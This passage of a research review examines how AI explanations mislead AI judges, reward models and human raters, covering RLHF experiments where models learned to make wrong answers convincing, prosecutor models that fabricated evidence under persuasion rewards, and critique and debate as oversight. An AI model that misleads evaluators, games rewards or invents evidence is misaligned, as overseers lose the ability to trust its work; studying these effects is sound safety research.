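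The judges had more trouble noticing missing steps than bad ones. The researchers deleted 70% of the middle steps and asked the judges to rate how complete the reasoning was on a scale from 0 to 4. The judges' average scores ranged from 2.9 to 3.3, while GPT-4.1 gave 2.2 when it could also see the full solution and the deleted steps. The gap is only a rough measure because the 2.2 also comes from an AI model, but it suggests that a model could leave out the weak part of an argument without losing much credit.

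Mittal and Arike call reasoning faithful if every step follows and no essential step is missing. A solution can meet both conditions without describing what actually produced the answer, and a judge that reads only the text cannot detect this.

### Rejecting correct work

Explanations can also make AI judges too strict. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, gave five AI overseers 19 tasks in which an assistant recommended a restaurant. In one task, the user wanted a French restaurant in Nashville with low prices, good food and good service. The overseer saw four restaurants, several customer reviews and the assistant's recommendation, and had to accept or reject it. The recommended restaurant either met every requirement or failed exactly one, in which case at least one review revealed the failure.

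The recommendation came alone or with an account of the steps the assistant claimed to have taken. The shortest account was a four-step summary, and a longer one went through each requirement in turn. The most elaborate version also claimed that the assistant had double-checked a particular requirement, and this claim was false when the recommendation was wrong. The analysis covered 4,551 judgments across all conditions.

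The overseers rejected over 99% of the wrong recommendations at every level of detail in the accounts, and they nearly always named the requirement that the restaurant did not meet. But three of the five overseers rejected many more correct recommendations when the account was elaborate. The table gives the share of correct recommendations that each of these three rejected with no account and with the most elaborate one.

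| Overseer | Reviews without restaurant names | Reviews with restaurant names |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 58% → 96% | 25% → 65% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 53% → 75% | 26% → 54% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37% → 58% | 5% → 30% |

The other two overseers, both versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus, changed much less. Without restaurant names, one rejected 30% of correct recommendations, up from 22%, and the other rejected 37%, up from 26%. Neither increase was statistically significant.

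Overseers rejected some correct recommendations because the reviews did not name the restaurant, and the overseers could not tell which restaurant a complaint was about. About 60% of the reasons they gave for rejecting correct recommendations mentioned this problem, and none did once the researchers added the names. Even with the names added, elaborate accounts still increased false rejections. In about half of the remaining cases, the overseer rejected a recommendation because no review confirmed that the restaurant met a requirement. The account listed many claims, and these overseers treated unconfirmed claims as false.

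Confidence scores would not have revealed the worst case. Qwen3-Next-80B's self-reported confidence averaged 94.4 out of 100 when it wrongly rejected a recommendation and 94.9 when it correctly accepted one.

In signal detection terms, the overseers' sensitivity changed little, but their criterion moved towards rejection. This shift could also distort training. Without restaurant names, the average true approval rate fell from 61% with no account to 40% with the most elaborate one, while the false approval rate stayed at or near zero. The incentive to be correct (h − f) therefore fell by about a third. But because the elaborate account lowered approval, a model trained on these verdicts would learn to leave it out, even when it was true.

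### Why judges become lenient in one test and strict in another

The experiments differ in what the judge could check. GPT-4o could rely only on its memory when it judged DeepSeek's factual answers, and the reasoning raised its false approval rate by 70 points. Cai and colleagues' judges had an image, and the increase was about 13 points on hard questions and 7 on easy ones. Chen and colleagues' overseers had text that exposed every error, and their false approval rate did not rise. This suggests that explanations mislead judges most when the judges have little usable evidence of their own.

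The explanations also differed in content. Cai and colleagues' justifications gave reasons for a particular answer, often by describing the image. The accounts in the restaurant tasks came from templates and mostly asserted that the assistant had checked each requirement, without quoting a review. This made them more like Cai and colleagues' empty explanations, which also made judges stricter, as did mismatched explanations and irrelevant sentences. Judges seem to be more approving when an explanation fits the case and more suspicious when they cannot connect it to the evidence.

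A model's reasoning can even provide evidence against its answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 caught more wrong answers when it read Qwen3-8B's reasoning, perhaps because that reasoning contained mistakes Claude could recognise. DeepSeek's reasoning may have contained fewer such mistakes.

Instructions probably matter as well. Chen and colleagues told the overseers that the assistant was sometimes wrong and that they should verify its claims, and every requirement had to hold. Mittal and Arike's judges reported errors in about half of the sound solutions when their task was to locate one. A judge told to look for faults may see more possible faults in a longer explanation.

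These explanations reconcile the results, but no experiment has tested them together. The studies used different judges, tasks and prompts, any of which could explain part of the difference in results. Chen and colleagues propose repeating their experiment with concealed errors. If elaborate accounts then raised false approvals among the same overseers, this would support the idea that visible evidence had protected them in the first experiment. The researchers could also replace the claimed checks with specific reasons, to test whether content matters separately.

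The results are more consistent on which judges are easiest to influence. Open models shifted most in two tests, becoming more lenient in Cai and colleagues' test and stricter in Chen and colleagues' test. But open models also tend to be smaller, and the two overseers that held steady in the restaurant tasks came from the same company, so we can't tell from these results what makes a judge robust. Strong judges can also be swayed, as GPT-4o was by DeepSeek's reasoning.

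### Trained reward models

The judges above are prompted general-purpose language models, not trained reward models. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) distinguishes outcome reward models, which score a complete response, including its reasoning, from process reward models, which score each step. Both kinds take the model's explanation as input, so it could influence the scores of either.

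A reward model scores answers instead of labelling them correct or incorrect, so the fixed-answer test needs a different measure. Researchers would have to compare how much an explanation raises the score of a wrong answer with how much it raises the score of a correct one. If explanations raise the scores of wrong answers more, training could favour those answers. If every explanation added the same amount, the ranking of responses would not change.

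There is little direct evidence on whether explanations sway AI judges and reward models. The closest test is in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (2025), where Xu, Dong and colleagues removed parts of solutions to mathematics problems and measured how much the reward models' scores changed. Scores changed most when only the final answer was left, so the reasoning strongly affects the score. However, they report only the size of the change, not whether scores rose or fell, or whether scores for wrong answers changed more than scores for correct ones. Some of the change may also have come from the unusual format, since reward models normally score full solutions.

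A reward model can still pick out better solutions when it cannot see the question. In one test, a reward model picked the best of eight solutions written by a small model. Its choices were correct 35.2% of the time with the question and 32.2% without it, compared with 24.8% for a single solution. It therefore kept about 70% of the benefit without the question. Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models mainly judge whether a solution is internally consistent. A fluent solution to the wrong problem could then score well, although a solution often repeats enough of the question for a reader to reconstruct it. When the researchers attached a different question, the benefit disappeared.

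Ferreira and colleagues tested whether reward models penalize candid explanations. They gave a model algebra problems with a "math book" that could contain the solution, and told it not to use the solutions. A reward model scored correct answers higher than wrong ones, but among the correct answers, it gave lower scores to those whose explanations said the model had used the book. The penalty is reasonable because the model had broken a rule, but the reward model cannot detect the same violation when the explanation omits it.

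When the researchers sampled 16 responses and kept the one with the highest score, accuracy rose from 75.2% to 93.6%, while the share of responses in which the model admitted using the book fell from 2.7% to 1.7%. Accuracy was 15 points lower when they replaced the relevant solution with an unrelated one, so the model was still using the book. That gap had been 18.8 points before selection, so selection did not increase the model's reliance on the book.

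A second task gives clearer evidence of growing reliance on information that the model's explanations mostly do not acknowledge. The model had to choose a pronoun for a sentence without relying on stereotypes about professions. Selecting the highest-scoring of 16 responses raised the share of stereotypical choices from 56.7% to 72.4%. The portion of this share that depended on seeing the profession grew from 7.6 to 20.9 points, while the share of explanations that acknowledged the profession's role rose only from 23.3% to 30.3%. These results are about whether the model was candid about how it reached its answer, so they do not show that reward models accept more wrong answers when they see explanations.

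Researchers outside the large AI companies usually cannot test those companies' reward models, so *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) used GPT-4o as a substitute. GPT-4o compared pairs of responses that gave the same answer to the same question, where only one acknowledged a cue in the prompt that had influenced the answer. It preferred the response that did not mention the cue 63–71% of the time, depending on the model that wrote it. This comes close to a fixed-answer test, but GPT-4o was prompted to judge the responses, and a trained reward model might behave differently.

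*RewardExplainer* (2026) tests trained reward models directly. It proposes features that may explain a model's scores, then adds each feature to some responses and removes it from others. One of its example features is a brief explanation of what an object is, given before the answer. Adding this or any of the other example features raised the score, and removing it lowered the score. Researchers could use the same procedure on matched sets of correct and wrong answers to measure which gain more from an explanation.

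## Does training make wrong answers more convincing?

Most of the experiments described so far tested explanations from models that did not change. For a feedback loop to form, training on ratings must also make later explanations better at winning approval for wrong answers. In one experiment, the share of wrong answers that human raters accepted rose by 18 to 24 percentage points after a single round of training. Critics later found that the training setup gave the model few ways to improve its score other than arguing better.

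### What a full demonstration needs

An experiment on the whole loop needs human raters, because a model can learn to get high scores from a reward model with text that no person would accept. It also needs gold labels, so that researchers can tell whether approval rose because the answers improved. The raters have to judge answers from the model before and after training, without knowing which version wrote them.

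Any training changes how a model writes, so researchers should compare a model trained on raters' judgments with one that goes through the same training but is rewarded only for correct answers. This separates the effect of the ratings from the effect of training in general. To show that the explanations caused the effect, researchers would need another model trained on ratings from raters who saw only the answers.

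Finally, the experiment has to run for several rounds, with the verdicts on each model used to train the next. One round can show that explanations became more convincing, but it takes several to show that the effect is growing, in which case the false approval rate would keep rising. Some raters should be new each round, since experienced raters may become warier of the model's style or more used to it.

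### One round of training with human raters

Wen and colleagues met most of these conditions for one round. They trained small language models, with about 7 billion parameters, on reading questions and programming problems.

On the reading task, the model chose between the correct answer and the wrong answer that had received the most human votes, then argued for its choice. It first learned to imitate answers and arguments from an earlier experiment on debate. The researchers then trained it further in two separate runs, each with its own reward model. The task-specific reward model predicted people's verdicts on answers with arguments, using verdicts that earlier researchers had collected without a time limit. The general reward model learned from Chatbot Arena, a public website where users pick the better of two chatbots' responses.

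The programming task had too few human verdicts to train a reward model. Raters in a pilot study wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests to check each program, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem. This reward correlated with raters' verdicts at 0.59, almost as high as the correlation between two raters (0.63). Passing the full set of tests correlated with the verdicts at only 0.49, so the verdicts depended less on whether the program was correct than on whether it passed the two easy tests. The programs came without written arguments, so this task can show a rise in false approvals but not an effect of explanations.

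The raters were better qualified than typical crowdworkers. For the reading task, the researchers hired 45 native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, and kept 35 after a practice round. They dropped people who were very inaccurate, especially those who simply agreed with the model. These raters earned $3 for a correct judgment and $1.50 for an incorrect one. For the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could write and run their own tests. Raters reported, in steps of 25%, how confident they were that the output was correct, and the researchers counted anything above 50% as approval.

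The table compares the raters' judgments of each model before and after training. The last column covers only the questions that both versions got wrong.

| Task and reward | Change in approval (points) | Raters' error rate | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
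| Programs, two easy tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' accuracy barely changed, so nearly all of the extra approval was undeserved.

Each question in the reading task had two possible answers, so when both versions of the model were wrong, they had chosen the same wrong answer and differed only in their arguments for it. The sample included about 100 such questions, so the standard error of the difference is about 7 points. An increase of 24 points is therefore very unlikely to be due to chance.

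Between 71% and 76% of raters on the reading task, and 90% on the programming task, made more errors with the trained model, so the result did not come from a few gullible raters. Raters also put in no less effort with the trained model. On the reading task they used the full three minutes for both versions, and on the programming task they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs.

Approval and error rates together also show whether raters merely became more lenient. About half of the reading answers were correct both before and after training. If exactly half were correct, the approval rate for correct answers rose by about 2 points with the general reward model and fell by about 10 points with the task-specific one. Raters became worse at telling correct answers from wrong ones, unlike the AI judges of images, which became more lenient toward both.

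When half of the answers are correct, the incentive to be correct (h − f) equals one minus twice the error rate. This incentive fell from about 0.18 to 0.04 with the general reward model and from 0.14 to −0.17 with the task-specific one. A negative value means evaluators approved wrong answers more often than correct ones. These estimates are rough, with standard errors of at least 0.06.

### What changed in the outputs

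Both versions of the model invented evidence for their answers. Before training, this evidence was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant, but after training it supported the answer. The untrained model also sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other, which raters noticed. The trained model stuck to one answer, and the errors in its reasoning were subtler.

Training changed the programs in a similar way. Wrong programs from the untrained model typically failed the first test a rater wrote, while those from the trained model could pass all of the rater's three to five tests. The trained model's programs were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so raters had to depend on their tests. In one case, the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the full set of tests and the untrained model's passed 58.3%, but the rater's tests found errors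 only in the untrained model's program.

Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the wrong programs automatically from the model's internal activity. The method had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had trained to write flawed code in response to a trigger, but it did little better than guessing on programs from the RLHF-trained model. A detector that works on planted deception may therefore miss errors that ordinary training has made convincing.

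### Rewarding correct answers instead

In the comparison runs, Wen and colleagues rewarded the reading model only for choosing the correct answer and the programming model only for passing every test. Raters then judged both models on 160 of the original 250 questions. Accuracy improved, and the false approval rate rose much less than with the original rewards.

On the reading task, the arguments were part of the reason. The reward depended only on the chosen answer, so it gave the model no incentive to argue well. Raters often found its arguments unconvincing and said they were unsure, which counted as withholding approval. On the programming task, raters became more confident and their confidence matched the truth better.

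This comparison supports the claim that the reward made the arguments more convincing, since the same kind of training without that reward had a much smaller effect. Approval rose only slightly, or even fell, for the models that had become more accurate, so a developer who selected models by approval could easily have preferred the ones that had become more persuasive.

### Missing stories and shortened problems

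Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, dispute that this was a standard form of RLHF. They had planned to build on the experiment but found problems in its code that the original paper does not mention.

The first problem is that both reward models scored answers without the story, using only the question, the two possible answers and the model's argument. The task-specific reward model had also learned to predict people's verdicts without any stories, so it could learn which arguments sounded right but not whether the story supported them.

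The second is that the model being trained rarely had enough of the story either. The code cut each story to a few hundred tokens, from an average of about 5,000. Chandna and colleagues asked GPT-4o to compare the full and shortened versions, and it judged that 86–88% of the shortened stories lacked enough information to determine the answer.

They discovered this after noticing that their own trained models gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time. The starting model the original researchers released chose B 88.5% of the time. A model that cannot work out the answer can always pick the same letter and be right about half the time. It can then raise its reward only by arguing better for whichever answer has that letter.

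The programming task had a milder version of the same problem. The code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited each program to 384 tokens. Chandna and colleagues suggest that the token limit may have encouraged dense programs, which could explain part of the loss of readability.

These flaws matter because training on ratings rewards persuasion mainly on questions that the model cannot answer correctly. Cutting the stories left the model unable to answer nearly nine in ten questions correctly, and withholding the stories from the reward models removed most of the reward for answering the rest correctly.

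### A partial re-run

Chandna and colleagues first repeated the training with the general reward model in roughly its original form. As before, the reward rose while accuracy slipped.

They then made several changes at once. They used Llama 3.1, a newer model that can process long texts, and gave the full story to both the model and the reward model. They had the model reason before answering, and told the reward model not to trust quotations that did not match the story. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as the reward increased, whereas in the original experiment it had gone from about 52% to about 50%.

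Another run kept the new model and prompts but shortened the stories again and withheld them from the reward model. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so the full stories accounted for most of the improvement. But accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose. Chandna and colleagues interpret this as the end of reward hacking, in which a model gains reward at the expense of the real goal.

That last run conflicts with part of their summary, which attributes the reward hacking entirely to the missing and shortened stories. The reward hacking disappeared while those flaws were still present, so the change of model or prompts must have made a difference too. They did not test the model and prompt changes separately.

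Their definition of reward hacking is also too narrow to cover the effect in the human experiment, because it requires accuracy to fall. Wen and colleagues' raters approved many more wrong answers even though accuracy stayed roughly the same. If a model's reward rises while its accuracy stays flat, the model could be learning to argue more convincingly, and only people reading its arguments could establish whether it is.

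Chandna and colleagues acknowledge that no people judged the arguments in their re-run and that their evidence is partial. They re-ran only one of the three setups, and examined the programming task mainly by checking how much text the code had cut. Each run took eight specialised processors about three days, which limited how much they could test. They accept that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, but think the reported effects are probably much larger than ordinary RLHF would produce.

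### What survives the critique

The original researchers replied that they had limited the information on purpose, to imitate people who have too little time to check a long article. They had not instructed the model to deceive raters or trained it on examples of deception. They also argued that many developers with small budgets shorten their texts.

The reply is more convincing as a defense of withholding the story from the reward model than of withholding it from the model being trained. Raters with three minutes do depend heavily on the argument, so a reward model without the story is an extreme version of a real problem, although the raters in the experiment could search the story. But a developer who wanted correct answers would not knowingly train a model to answer questions about a text without showing it the text. The paper presents its method as standard RLHF, so a reader could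 not have known about either restriction.

The critique does not apply to how the researchers collected the raters' verdicts, so those verdicts remain good evidence. People accepted the same wrong answers more often when they read the trained model's arguments. The model learned to write those arguments for a reward model that never received the story, but they also misled people who had the story. So a persuasive style learned from one evaluator can persuade another evaluator that has better evidence.

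If the comparison run used the same shortened stories, then lack of information alone did not make the arguments much more convincing, and the reward also had to favour convincing arguments.

The experiment does not support any estimate of how much ordinary RLHF raises false approvals. It is better read as a test of an unfavourable case, where the model usually cannot find the answer and the evaluator that trains it cannot check it. Real training includes such cases, for instance when a model answers an obscure question and the reward model has no source to consult. But it also includes many questions where being right is the easier way to get approval, as seems to have happened in the re-run with full stories.

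A more accurate model may still make its remaining errors more convincing. Suppose the false approval rate in the re-run had risen from 46.7% to 70.2%, as it did in the original experiment with the same type of reward model. Because accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, raters would have accepted fewer wrong answers, about 20 per 100 questions instead of 24. Users would be better off overall, but raters would catch only 30% of the errors instead of 53%. Testing whether this happens would require repeating the human ratings with the corrected models.

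### Assertive wording

Researchers had suspected a link between training on ratings and convincing errors before this experiment. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) studied assertive writing, one simple way to sound convincing. They gave several models hidden instructions to respond either cautiously and uncertainly or with authority. Crowdworkers marked the errors in the responses, and the researchers checked 300 of them themselves to estimate the true error rates.

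The crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, but missed more in assertive responses and fewer in cautious ones. They reported more errors in cautious responses than in ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer in the cautious responses. The cautious responses tended to be shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong.

The instructions changed the content as well as the tone. Comparing the crowdworkers' counts with the researchers' own counts deals with much of this problem, but the researchers knew what they were testing and do not describe their labels as strictly unbiased.

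A separate group of crowdworkers rated overall quality, and their ratings correlated with assertiveness at 0.68. Assertiveness may have raised the quality ratings, or better responses may have seemed more assertive. If assertiveness itself raises ratings, training on such ratings will make models more assertive.

Hosking and colleagues looked for signs of this in existing models. At the same quality rating, responses from Llama 2 13B, which Meta had trained with RLHF, were more assertive than those from Cohere's Command 52B, which had learned from preference scores without RLHF. They call this preliminary evidence because the two models differed in many other ways. Cohere also employed two of the three researchers. Still, Command was rated well and worded its responses modestly, which suggests that a model can improve without becoming more assertive.

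Wen and colleagues improved on this comparison by testing the same model before and after training. Their examples suggest that training changed more than the model's tone, because its arguments became more consistent and its invented evidence more relevant.

### Rewarding persuasion alone

In the simulated trials by Wei and colleagues, training with a reward that took no account of the truth multiplied a model's fabricated claims. The cases came from records of London's Old Bailey court between 1674 and 1913. One AI model played the prosecutor and had three turns to persuade another, playing a juror, that the defendant should be convicted. The prosecutor was supposed to use only the list of evidence it received. Its reward was the increase in the juror's stated probability of conviction, plus a small bonus for correct formatting.

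A sceptical juror began at a probability of 0.1. An untrained prosecutor raised that probability by 0.37 or 0.49 on average, depending on the model. After 100 training steps, both prosecutors raised it by 0.86.

The researchers checked each trial for 42 persuasion strategies and classed 11 of them as misaligned. Some of these distort the evidence, and others put improper pressure on the juror. Training increased the average number of different misaligned strategies per trial by more than 25%. The largest increases were in false information, misrepresentation of real evidence and pressure to change a belief. One of the models included false information in nearly every trial after training against the sceptical juror, compared with 73% of trials after training against a neutral juror. A sceptical evaluator who cannot detect false information may therefore push a model towards inventing it.

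The same models also fabricated more on tasks outside their training, when they played a seller persuading someone to view a house or a nutritionist advising a patient.

Across 8,800 trials, logical argument, false information and misrepresentation were all associated with larger changes in the juror's belief. Because the reward did not distinguish honest methods from dishonest ones, training could reinforce whichever successful method the model found first.

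The model did not always recognise that the claims it had invented were false. The researchers took fabricated claims from different stages of training and asked the model whether each was a true fact about the case. Claims from later stages were easier to identify as false, but the later versions of the model identified fewer of them. They did even worse when asked mid-trial, while still playing the prosecutor.

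Wei and colleagues then tried several ways to reduce the misaligned strategies:

- **Instructions and clean examples.** Describing the acceptable and unacceptable strategies reduced misaligned ones by 6–14% before training. Fine-tuning on honest examples as well reduced them by 16–45%. Most of the benefit disappeared once the model trained for persuasion. Its written reasoning sometimes noted that a strategy was forbidden, and the argument used it anyway.
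- **Penalties.** Subtracting 0.3 from the reward for each misaligned strategy reduced their number by 55–57% after 200 steps. But the prosecutor's persuasiveness then improved by only 26–27%. Starting from honest examples written by a stronger model gave a better balance, with 61–72% fewer misaligned strategies and a 31–49% gain in persuasiveness.
- **Learning to recognise fabrications.** Extra training made the model almost perfect at identifying invented evidence, but it used about as many misaligned strategies as before.

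The penalties mainly reduced pressure and were less effective against distortion, which is the greater danger to an evaluator judging whether an answer is correct. The same AI model played the juror, assigned the penalties and counted the misaligned strategies afterwards, so some of the measured reduction could reflect distortions that it failed to detect.

These experiments differ from RLHF in two ways. The juror was an AI model, so the results do not show that people would believe the fabrications. The prosecutor also had to argue for conviction every time, so it could never earn more reward by changing its conclusion to fit the evidence. A model trained on ratings can usually choose a different answer. The reading experiment with shortened stories resembled the prosecutor's situation, because the model could choose its answer but had little basis for choosing well.

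### Explanations chosen with a model of human behaviour

RLHF uses predictions of people's judgments to shape a model's outputs. Li and Yin (2024) tested a more direct version of this idea in *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*. They modeled how people respond to AI advice and explanations, then used that model to select explanations that would steer people towards a chosen decision, without changing the AI's advice.

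When the researchers selected explanations to cause harm, people's decisions treated some groups less fairly. When they selected explanations to improve accuracy, people made more correct decisions in three of four tasks. In both cases, people rated the selected explanations about as transparent and useful as ordinary ones, so most apparently noticed nothing wrong.

The explanations were scores for how much each feature had contributed to the AI's advice, not written arguments, so the results may not apply to a chatbot's prose. They still make the transfer from reward model to human rater less surprising, because even a simple prediction of people's behaviour was accurate enough to be used to influence them. They also suggest that raters' opinions of an explanation are a poor safeguard against manipulation.

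### A second round

None of these experiments used people's verdicts on a trained model to train the next one. Wolf and colleagues simulated four rounds of this cycle, but persuasion could not mislead their simulated raters.

A second round of training could have a different effect from the first. In the reading experiment with the task-specific reward model, wrong answers had become more likely than correct ones to win approval. A reward model that learned from those verdicts would probably have made the problem worse. In the re-run with full stories, correct answers became much more common, and new verdicts might have strengthened the reward for accuracy. Raters could also learn to distrust a style that had fooled them before, especially if they later found out which answers were wrong.

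A false approval rate also has less room to grow after each increase. Once it reaches 70%, it can rise by another 24 points only once. Later increases could easily be smaller than the first and still matter, for example if each round added 5 points.

A study the size of Wen and colleagues' would probably miss an increase that small. With about 100 wrong answers per model, it could reliably detect only differences of about 19 points or more, if different raters judged separate samples. An 80% chance of detecting a rise from 65% to 70% would require about 1,400 wrong answers from each model. At three minutes per answer, rating the wrong answers alone would take about 70 hours per model, compared with 150 hours for the whole original study.

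## Can AI critics and debate restore an independent check?

If a model's explanation misleads an evaluator, a second model might expose the problem. In critique, the second model looks for and reports flaws in the answer. In debate, two models argue for different answers and the evaluator chooses between them. Both methods give the evaluator arguments against the answer as well as for it. Debate has made people's judgments more accurate in some experiments, but people who already know which answer a model prefers have been hard to help.

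### How critique works

A model answers a question and explains its answer. A critic, which may be a different model or another copy of the same one, reads all of this and writes its objections, or reports that it found none. The evaluator then checks the objections and gives a verdict.

Critique relies on flaws being easier to point out than to hide. A person might need an hour to find the bad step in a long proof, but only seconds to check one line for a division by zero once someone has pointed to it. The evaluator can therefore check the critic's claims without having to trust the critic. The method fails if the critic cannot find the flaw, or if the evaluator cannot tell a real flaw from an invented one.

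A critic can also make evaluators too strict. In the worked example, raters accepted 90% of correct answers and 55% of wrong ones when the model used its persuasive style. Suppose a good critic lowers these rates to 85% and 25%. The incentive to be correct (h − f) then rises from 0.35 to 0.60. A critic that objects to nearly everything might instead lower them to 55% and 20%. Raters would catch more errors than with the good critic, but the incentive would return to 0.35 because they would also reject almost half of the correct answers.

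### How debate works

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in *AI Safety via Debate* (2018). In a common version, researchers take a question with two possible answers and assign one answer to each of two copies of a model. Each copy writes an opening argument, reads the other's, and replies for a fixed number of rounds. A judge, who may be a person or a weaker model, reads the transcript and picks an answer. If developers use the debate for training, the verdict also determines each copy's reward.

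In the earlier contract example, a model claimed that the notice period was 30 days and cited clause 14, which was about late payments. An opponent arguing for 60 days could quote the words "late payments" from that clause. The judge would need to read only that clause to reject the model's argument.

Debate was originally based on the premise that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*). This premise may not hold when a wrong answer has a short, appealing argument and the correct answer depends on technical detail that the judge cannot follow.

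### Early experiments

In two early studies, critiques written by language models helped people find flaws in summaries and in code written by models, but the critics also invented some problems (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022; McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024; both summarised in Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*). Saunders and colleagues found that larger models were better critics, but that their own answers were harder to criticise. Whether critique keeps working as models improve therefore depends partly on whether models get better at criticising faster than their answers get harder to criticise.

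In the first experiments, debates of one or two turns did not significantly help people answer questions about long stories. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) then gave the story to the debaters and hid it from the judges. They compared debate with "consultancy", in which a single adviser argues for one answer, which is wrong half the time. Judges were more accurate with debate, at least when the debaters were people. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) found a similar advantage with AI debaters. More persuasive debaters made judges more accurate, while stronger advisers made them less accurate because judges agreed with them more often.

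Part of this advantage came from debaters quoting the hidden story. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested weak AI judges on many kinds of task. When the debaters had no information that the judge lacked, debate did not consistently beat asking the judge to answer alone.

An adviser that is wrong half the time is also easy to beat, because a judge who always follows it scores only 50%. Real models are usually right more often than that, so Kenton, Siegel and colleagues also tested "open consultancy", in which the adviser chooses which answer to defend. Debate did not consistently make judges more accurate than open consultancy did. Judges did better with debate when the model's preferred answer was wrong, but worse when that answer was right.

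### Helping people who know the model's answer

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues tested whether simple methods could help people under this harder standard in *Confirmation bias* (2025), and published a shorter account as *Confirmation Bias* (2026). The questions covered contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers, and few participants knew the subjects well.

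In the first experiment, 192 people each answered four questions, discussed them with GPT-3.5 and could then change their answers. The researchers told participants that the model was usually right, and gave each person three questions that it answered correctly when asked directly and one that it got wrong. Before the conversation, half of the participants also read two arguments written by a language model, one for each answer.

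In the second experiment, 106 freelancers each worked through 48 questions over several weeks. For every question, they gave a probability for each possible answer and then read GPT-4's answer and explanation. The instructions described the model's answers as "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". Participants then updated their probabilities, spent about 20 minutes researching the question online and gave their final probabilities. Half of them also received six questions written by GPT-4 to guide their research into whether its answer was right.

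In both experiments, someone who always accepted the model's answer would have been right 75% of the time.

| What participants had | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| Conversation with the model | 69% |
| Conversation and arguments for both answers | 73% |
| Model's answer and online research | 74% |
| Model's answer, online research and suggested questions | 73% |
| Online research only (10 people) | 73% |

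Neither form of help significantly improved overall accuracy. No group did better than it would have by accepting all of the model's answers, and people who only talked to the model did significantly worse. The second experiment had large enough groups that a benefit of more than a point or two is unlikely.

Reading arguments for both answers somewhat reduced the model's influence. Talking to the model multiplied the odds people gave its preferred answer by about 3 if they had read these arguments, and by about 5 if they had not. In an exploratory analysis, people who had read both arguments were more accurate when the model was wrong. But their probabilities were less accurate on average, because the model was right three times out of four and they moved less towards its answer.

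After talking to the model, people correctly answered 72 of the 192 questions it had got wrong. Recchia and colleagues read these 72 conversations. In 40, the person got the model to contradict itself or pieced together the answer from several of its replies. In another 20, the model switched to supporting the correct answer. Looking for contradictions would work less well against a model that was wrong but consistent.

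### Research that makes people more confident in errors

In the second experiment, people who researched the model's wrong answers became more confident in them. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to seek out and overweight evidence for what one already believes. Several participants wrote that they accepted the AI's answer because they had found nothing to contradict it.

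A wrong explanation can contain many true statements, so confirming a few of them is weak evidence that its conclusion is right. Suppose a correct explanation makes ten claims, all true, and a wrong one makes ten claims, nine of them true. Someone who thinks the model has a 75% chance of being right checks three of the claims at random and finds them all true. They should raise their estimate only to about 81%, but they will raise it much further if they treat each confirmed claim as strong support for the conclusion.

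The suggested questions often failed to direct people to the error. Domain experts reviewed the twelve questions that GPT-4 had answered wrongly and judged that only 39% of its suggestions, and 55% of those it had labelled high priority, were likely to help a non-expert find the correct answer. In the first wave, people with the suggestions scored 72%, slightly below the 74% scored by people without them. This difference disappeared in the second wave, when the researchers paid $15 for every correct answer.

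Seeing the model's answer first may have made the later help less effective. In an ideal debate, the judge starts without a strong opinion and does not know which side the model favours, whereas a rater who checks a finished answer always knows which answer the model chose. Recchia and colleagues point out that hiding the answer might not remove the bias, because people may also guess what a capable model would say.

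These results provide little evidence about more elaborate methods. The researchers did not test expert judges or debates with several turns, and each question had only two possible answers. They also acknowledged that the suggested questions were of middling quality. They knew of no published experiment with human judges and a leading model as the adviser in which an oversight method had beaten open consultancy.

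### A strategy that looks like oversight

Bowman and colleagues found that people with a chatbot beat both the chatbot alone and unaided people. Recchia and colleagues also offer a less optimistic explanation for some of these results, suggesting that people may have answered when they knew the answer and deferred to the chatbot when they did not. On the exam questions, conversations with the chatbot averaged 4.5 turns for people who answered correctly and 5.6 for those who answered incorrectly, and accuracy was highest when people did not consult it at all.

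A person can score well with that strategy without evaluating the model's arguments. Suppose the person knows the answers to 25% of the questions, and the model gets 60% right, both overall and on the questions the person doesn't know. The person scores 70% by deferring to the model on those questions. But once the model correctly answers every question the person can, the strategy is no better than accepting every answer the model gives.

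Conversation length is only indirect evidence, since people probably talk longer about harder questions. The pattern also did not appear for questions about long stories, where participants rarely already knew the answer. The gain on those questions may therefore have come from participants actually evaluating what the chatbot wrote.

### Debates with human judges

Two recent studies found that debate helped people more than a single adviser did. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged factual claims about COVID-19. Their accuracy rose by 6.9 points after a debate and fell by 1.3 points after they heard from one adviser.

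Carro and colleagues asked people about 10 scientific and technological topics that few of them knew well, such as supersonic aircraft. About half began with a false general belief about their topic. Each person chose between two specific statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each copy had three turns of up to 100 words. In the comparison condition, a single copy defended an assigned statement and the participant could ask it questions.

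| Method | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, then an unweighted group vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
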